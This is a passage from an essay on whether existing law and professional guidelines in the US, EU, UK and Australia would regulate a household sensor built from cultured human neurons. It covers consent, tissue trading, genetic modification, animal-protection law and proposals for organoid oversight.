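If the sensor only had to detect sour milk, the maker could go further and replace the neurons with kidney cells that carried odour receptors, much as Koniku may have done. A standard human kidney cell line would still trouble people who object to human tissue in appliances, but using cells from another species would avoid that objection too.

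## Laws and guidelines that would govern such a product

Most of the precautions in that table would be voluntary. Existing law protects the person who gives the cells, the workers who handle them and the household that buys the sensor, but very little of it concerns the neurons. In *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, Prabhune (2025) reports Greely's explanation for this gap, given around the time of a November 2025 meeting Greely helped organise. Separate committees review research on people and on animals, but organoids are neither, so nobody is responsible for them in their own right.

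### Taking the donor's cells

In the United States, the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) governs research on human subjects that federal agencies conduct or fund. A donor counts as a subject if researchers take a sample from her, or if they use a stored sample from which they could readily identify her. She must give informed consent, and where relevant the consent form must state that others may profit from her cells and whether she will share in the profit. Work on a purchased cell line does not count as research on a human subject if the laboratory cannot readily identify the donor. The rule requires agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years, which matters because every cartridge would contain the donor's genome.

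A company that developed a door sensor containing living neurons with its own money would generally be outside the Common Rule. The donor would not own the resulting cells. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a patient had no property claim to a cell line made from his spleen, but that his doctor should have told him about the commercial interest. The federal ban on selling organs covers only transplants, and the Food and Drug Administration's tissue rules (21 CFR 1271) cover only cells meant for a human recipient.

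In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent for storing and using a donor's cells in research on disorders or on how the body works. *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026 by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, explains that the Act excludes material created outside the body. The Act therefore stops applying once a laboratory has turned the donor's skin cells into a stem cell line, and no other UK regulator takes over. Parliament passed the Act in response to scandals over hospitals that had kept organs, and had no reason at the time to consider neural organoids. If the company only wants to make sensors, the Act may not cover the original sample either, because recognising visitors has little to do with disorders or how the body works. Taking the sample without consent would still be unlawful under the general law.

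The European Union has no general law on human tissue for industrial use. Its 2004 directive on tissues and cells applies to cells meant for human recipients, as does Regulation 2024/1938, which replaces it in August 2027. Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits making the human body and its parts a source of financial gain, but the Charter binds EU institutions and member states, so it doesn't directly prohibit sales by companies. Article 16-1 of the French Civil Code denies property rights in the body, its elements and its products, but suppliers already sell human cell lines to laboratories, so the article may not rule out selling a cartridge of human neurons. Germany's strict laws on embryonic stem cells don't restrict the reprogrammed adult cells that the example device would use.

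Australia comes closest to a ban. The Human Tissue Act 1983 of New South Wales prohibits trading in human tissue, including substances extracted from the body, and other states have broadly similar laws. The Act exempts processed tissue sold for therapeutic, medical or scientific purposes on a doctor's directions, but a sensor that detects sour milk has none of these purposes. The wording leaves room to argue over whether the ban covers neurons grown in a dish. The company's best defence would be that nobody extracted those neurons from a body, but a prosecutor could answer that they descend from cells that somebody did extract.

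### Moving from a laboratory to a home

Many laboratory safety rules protect workers. The US Bloodborne Pathogens Standard (29 CFR 1910.1030) requires employers to protect staff from infectious human material, and EU Directive 2000/54 covers cell cultures that could cause infection, allergy or poisoning at work. These duties apply in the factory but not in the owner's home, because nobody there is an employee.

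Consumer law would apply to the sale of such a device. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) requires makers to analyse a product's risks and sell it only if it is safe, and the UK's General Product Safety Regulations 2005 impose a similar duty to sell only safe products. The US Consumer Product Safety Act does not generally require approval before sale, but companies must report defects that could cause serious harm, and regulators can order recalls. The Australian Consumer Law allows bans and recalls but contains no general duty to sell only safe goods. All these laws are about harm to people and, in some cases, their property, so they would cover a cartridge leaking bacteria but not suffering in the neurons.

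Genetic modification would make more difference. Koniku planned to give its neurons extra genes for odour receptors, and a maker of a smell sensor might do the same. EU Directive 2009/41, on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, defines micro-organisms to include animal cells in culture. Containment that is practical in a laboratory would be hard to guarantee once the devices were sold, so the company would probably need consent under Directive 2001/18 to put modified cells on the market. It would have to submit an environmental risk assessment and label the product as containing genetically modified organisms. Great Britain has kept a similar system. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 exempts much routine laboratory work, but not intentional release into the environment.

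A company could argue that mature neurons aren't organisms in the legal sense, because they no longer divide. Regulators might reply that a culture usually contains other cells that still divide. Human neurons die quickly outside warm medium, so the environmental risk would be very small either way, and a regulator might well give consent. The United States has no general statute on genetically modified organisms. The National Institutes of Health has guidelines on work with recombinant DNA, which bind institutions that receive its funding for such work.

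The company could avoid most of these rules by reprogramming the donor's cells with a method that leaves no foreign DNA behind. This would be feasible for a face sensor, because its neurons don't need odour receptors.

The strictest rules for posting a cartridge would apply to its battery. Under the United Nations' model rules for dangerous goods, human cells that carry no pathogens do not count as an infectious substance. Modified cells may need their own classification, unless the countries along the route have authorised their use. A lithium-ion battery of more than 100 watt-hours needs full dangerous-goods handling when sent by air, and running a CL1 for two days would take about eleven times that capacity.

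Disposal rules have a similar gap. The EU's directive on electronic waste (2012/19) makes producers pay for collecting and treating old appliances, which would cover the chip and pump. Clinical waste laws mainly cover hospitals and laboratories, and would not clearly stop an owner from putting used neurons in the household rubbish, although rules on modified organisms might require the company to ensure the cells were dead first.

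Advertising law would limit what the company could say about the neurons. A maker might be able to cite a definition to defend calling its sensor "sentient" in the loose sense, but the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29) treats even a factually correct claim as misleading if it is likely to deceive buyers. The company could also be subject to the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires private companies to obtain a written release before they collect scans of people's faces, whether or not the device contains neurons. If the sensor sent its scans to the company, every visitor would have to sign a release.

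### Animal-protection laws

Animal-protection laws cover specified kinds of animals, and a neuron culture isn't an animal. The UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (ASPA) protects living vertebrates other than humans, and cephalopods such as octopuses. EU Directive 2010/63 and the Australian code on animals in science cover much the same groups. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes even whole mice and rats bred for research, so it could hardly protect a dish of mouse neurons.

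Some of these laws would apply earlier in production if a company took its neurons directly from animals. The EU directive, for instance, covers mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. These laws would not cover neurons grown from mouse stem cells, and ASPA would not cover even an intact insect brain.

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 applies to ministers' decisions and imposes no duties on manufacturers. It created a committee that reviews how government policy affects animal welfare. The Act recognises crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient but does not mention tissue.

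### What the professional guidelines require

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the most widely used guidelines on stem cells. Its *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) places ordinary cell culture and organoids in Category 1A, which is exempt from specialised review once the usual laboratory committees have assessed the work. The ISSCR finds no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids that would justify further review, but it tells researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together.

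This statement was already in the 2021 version, since the latest revision changed only the sections on embryo models (ISSCR, 2025). The society therefore made its judgement before the Pong paper appeared and before anyone could buy a CL1.

The guidelines are stricter about donors. Consent must cover possible commercial applications, and for stem cells, donors should also be told that a line could live indefinitely, match them genetically and go to researchers elsewhere for unforeseen purposes. A laboratory may buy a line from a supplier if the supplier respected the original consent and the standards of the time. The guidelines make an explicit allowance for historical lines such as HeLa, which came from Henrietta Lacks. For skin or blood cells, they provide for reimbursing a donor's expenses but do not cover royalties.

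None of these guidelines legally binds a company. Universities, funders and journals can require researchers to follow them, but a firm that pays for its own research and publishes little can ignore them. The guidelines also concern research, so they give no advice on selling devices that contain neurons to households.

The US National Academies reviewed the field in a 2021 report, which has no legal force. Its chapter *Oversight and Governance* describes a "patchwork of oversight" and notes that people's views on this research are strongly held and often inconsistent. According to the report, organoids were extremely unlikely to feel pain or become conscious in the foreseeable future, but the question should be revisited as they grew more complex.

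Two other sets of guidelines focus more on the tissue itself. HYBRIDA, an EU-funded project, proposes four ethical categories for organoid research and prioritizes complex neural organoids, in which consciousness or suffering might emerge, for specific ethical review. China's national ethics committee issued guidelines in April 2025 that may be the first to focus on organoids. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, they call for specialist review committees, consent that donors can renew when research changes direction, and several methods of monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness. They set no numerical thresholds, so a laboratory monitoring its organoids would not know which reading should make it stop.

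### Calls for new oversight

Many organoid researchers now want more than this. In November 2025, a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers that included Sergiu Pașca and Paola Arlotta called in *Science* for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. They wanted more centralised oversight, guidance specific to organoids, and public involvement. These measures would be useful, but they would not by themselves give anyone the power to stop a sale.

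At the November meeting, the law professor Nita Farahany proposed replacing broad consent with continuing governance, for example through panels that include patients' families. After the meeting, Greely told Stanford Law School that he saw no obvious consensus on what form oversight should take. All the panellists in the discussion that Prabhune describes agreed that present organoids are not conscious, on definitions that involve forming and keeping memories. Memory is a poor test of consciousness for a living-neuron device, because a culture could remember the lodger for months without feeling anything, or forget everything in 45 minutes and still find its pulses unpleasant.

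Some proposals would build on existing committees. The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation* reports that many American research institutions have stem cell committees, some of which review all organoid work. In the same article, the neuroscientist Guo-li Ming calls for limits on research that aims to create organoids with states resembling consciousness, primitive senses or pain. Connecting a camera to an assembloid would arguably fall under such a limit, but a private manufacturer may have no committee to apply it.

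In Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, Alysson Muotri, who founded an organoid company himself, calls the ISSCR's position too conservative and wants a broader group than stem cell biologists to rewrite it. Boyd Lomax of Johns Hopkins suggests that a conscious organoid should receive oversight like that for research animals. Lavazza doesn't think growing one would necessarily be unethical, since scientists already experiment on conscious mice. His comparison supports research more than manufacturing, because the law limits what people can use mice for.

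The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers new legislation on neural organoids premature because it regards present organoids as models of brain tissue and sees no sign that they are complex enough for sentience. It recommends guidance that would define sentience for this purpose and identify features that should trigger closer ethical scrutiny. It also recommends that research institutions keep records of all their organoid projects, that tissue banks refuse requests from abroad for uses that fall short of British legal or ethical standards, and that the government prepare ways to regulate new biotechnologies quickly if evidence of sentience emerges.

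The Council wants its guidance to be useful to private companies, which may have no established ethics review, but the guidance would be voluntary. Waiting for evidence is also riskier with a consumer product than with research, because a million units could be in homes before the evidence arrived.

### Birch's proposals

Birch offers two responses to organoids that become sentience candidates, for example by acquiring a working brainstem that regulates arousal. The government could ban the creation of that type of organoid, for a fixed period or indefinitely, while still allowing simpler ones. Or it could permit research under a licensing system modelled on ASPA, in which an ethics board weighs the expected benefits against the possible suffering and considers whether a simpler organoid would be enough.

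Either response could stop the assembloid device. A ban on creating a type of tissue would apply whatever the tissue was for. Under a licensing system, the maker would have to justify using a sentience candidate to recognise visitors when an ordinary chip can do it. ASPA also requires licences for the premises, the project and the person doing the work, which makes little sense for a household. Because ASPA regulates scientific procedures, a law modelled on it would have to cover manufacture and sale explicitly.

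One objection is that animal law is the wrong place for human tissue. Birch considers this a problem of wording and suggests that a separate statute might be wiser politically. Another objection is that nobody can give an agreed probability that an organoid is sentient, so a board could not weigh the harm. He replies that boards can compare risks in broad terms, and that a possible harm to an organoid may be easier to justify than a certain harm to a mouse. This is a good reply when the organoid replaces a mouse, but using an organoid in a door sensor would not spare any mice.

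Birch opposes any general ban on organoid research because it could push scientists back towards experimenting on animals. A ban on household products would hardly affect that research.

A harder problem is that companies could design around the threshold, for example by leaving out midbrain tissue and letting the base unit control the neurons' activity. Birch's rule covers artificial brainstems too, but an inspector would have to decide whether a resting schedule in the software counted as one. A law based on that rule alone would also miss tissue that became a sentience candidate in some other way.

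### Whether any rule would stop the device today

The table applies present law to a flat culture of human neurons from a consenting donor, sold as a household sensor.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does tissue law cover the cultured neurons? | No, outside medical uses | Not at EU level, and national laws vary | No | Possibly, through bans on trading in tissue |
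| Must a regulator approve the sale of unmodified neurons? | No | No | No | No, unless the trading ban applies |
| Must a regulator approve the sale of genetically modified neurons? | No general requirement | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Does animal law protect the neurons? | No | No | No | No |

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, no rule specific to living neurons would clearly stop the device, provided the maker used unmodified cells and the product was safe for its owner. The most serious obstacle is Australia's bans on trading in tissue, but Parliament or a court could remove it by deciding that cells grown in a dish do not count as tissue. Patent law would not prevent sales. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that organoids from reprogrammed adult cells can be patented in the UK if they meet the usual conditions, including that their commercial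 use does not offend public policy or morality. If the sensor failed that condition, the company could not keep a patent on it, but selling it would not become illegal.

The answers would be the same for the assembloid device, because none of the laws in the table depends on how the neurons are organised. A company could add thalamic tissue, midbrain tissue and control of the camera without needing any new permission meant to protect the neurons.
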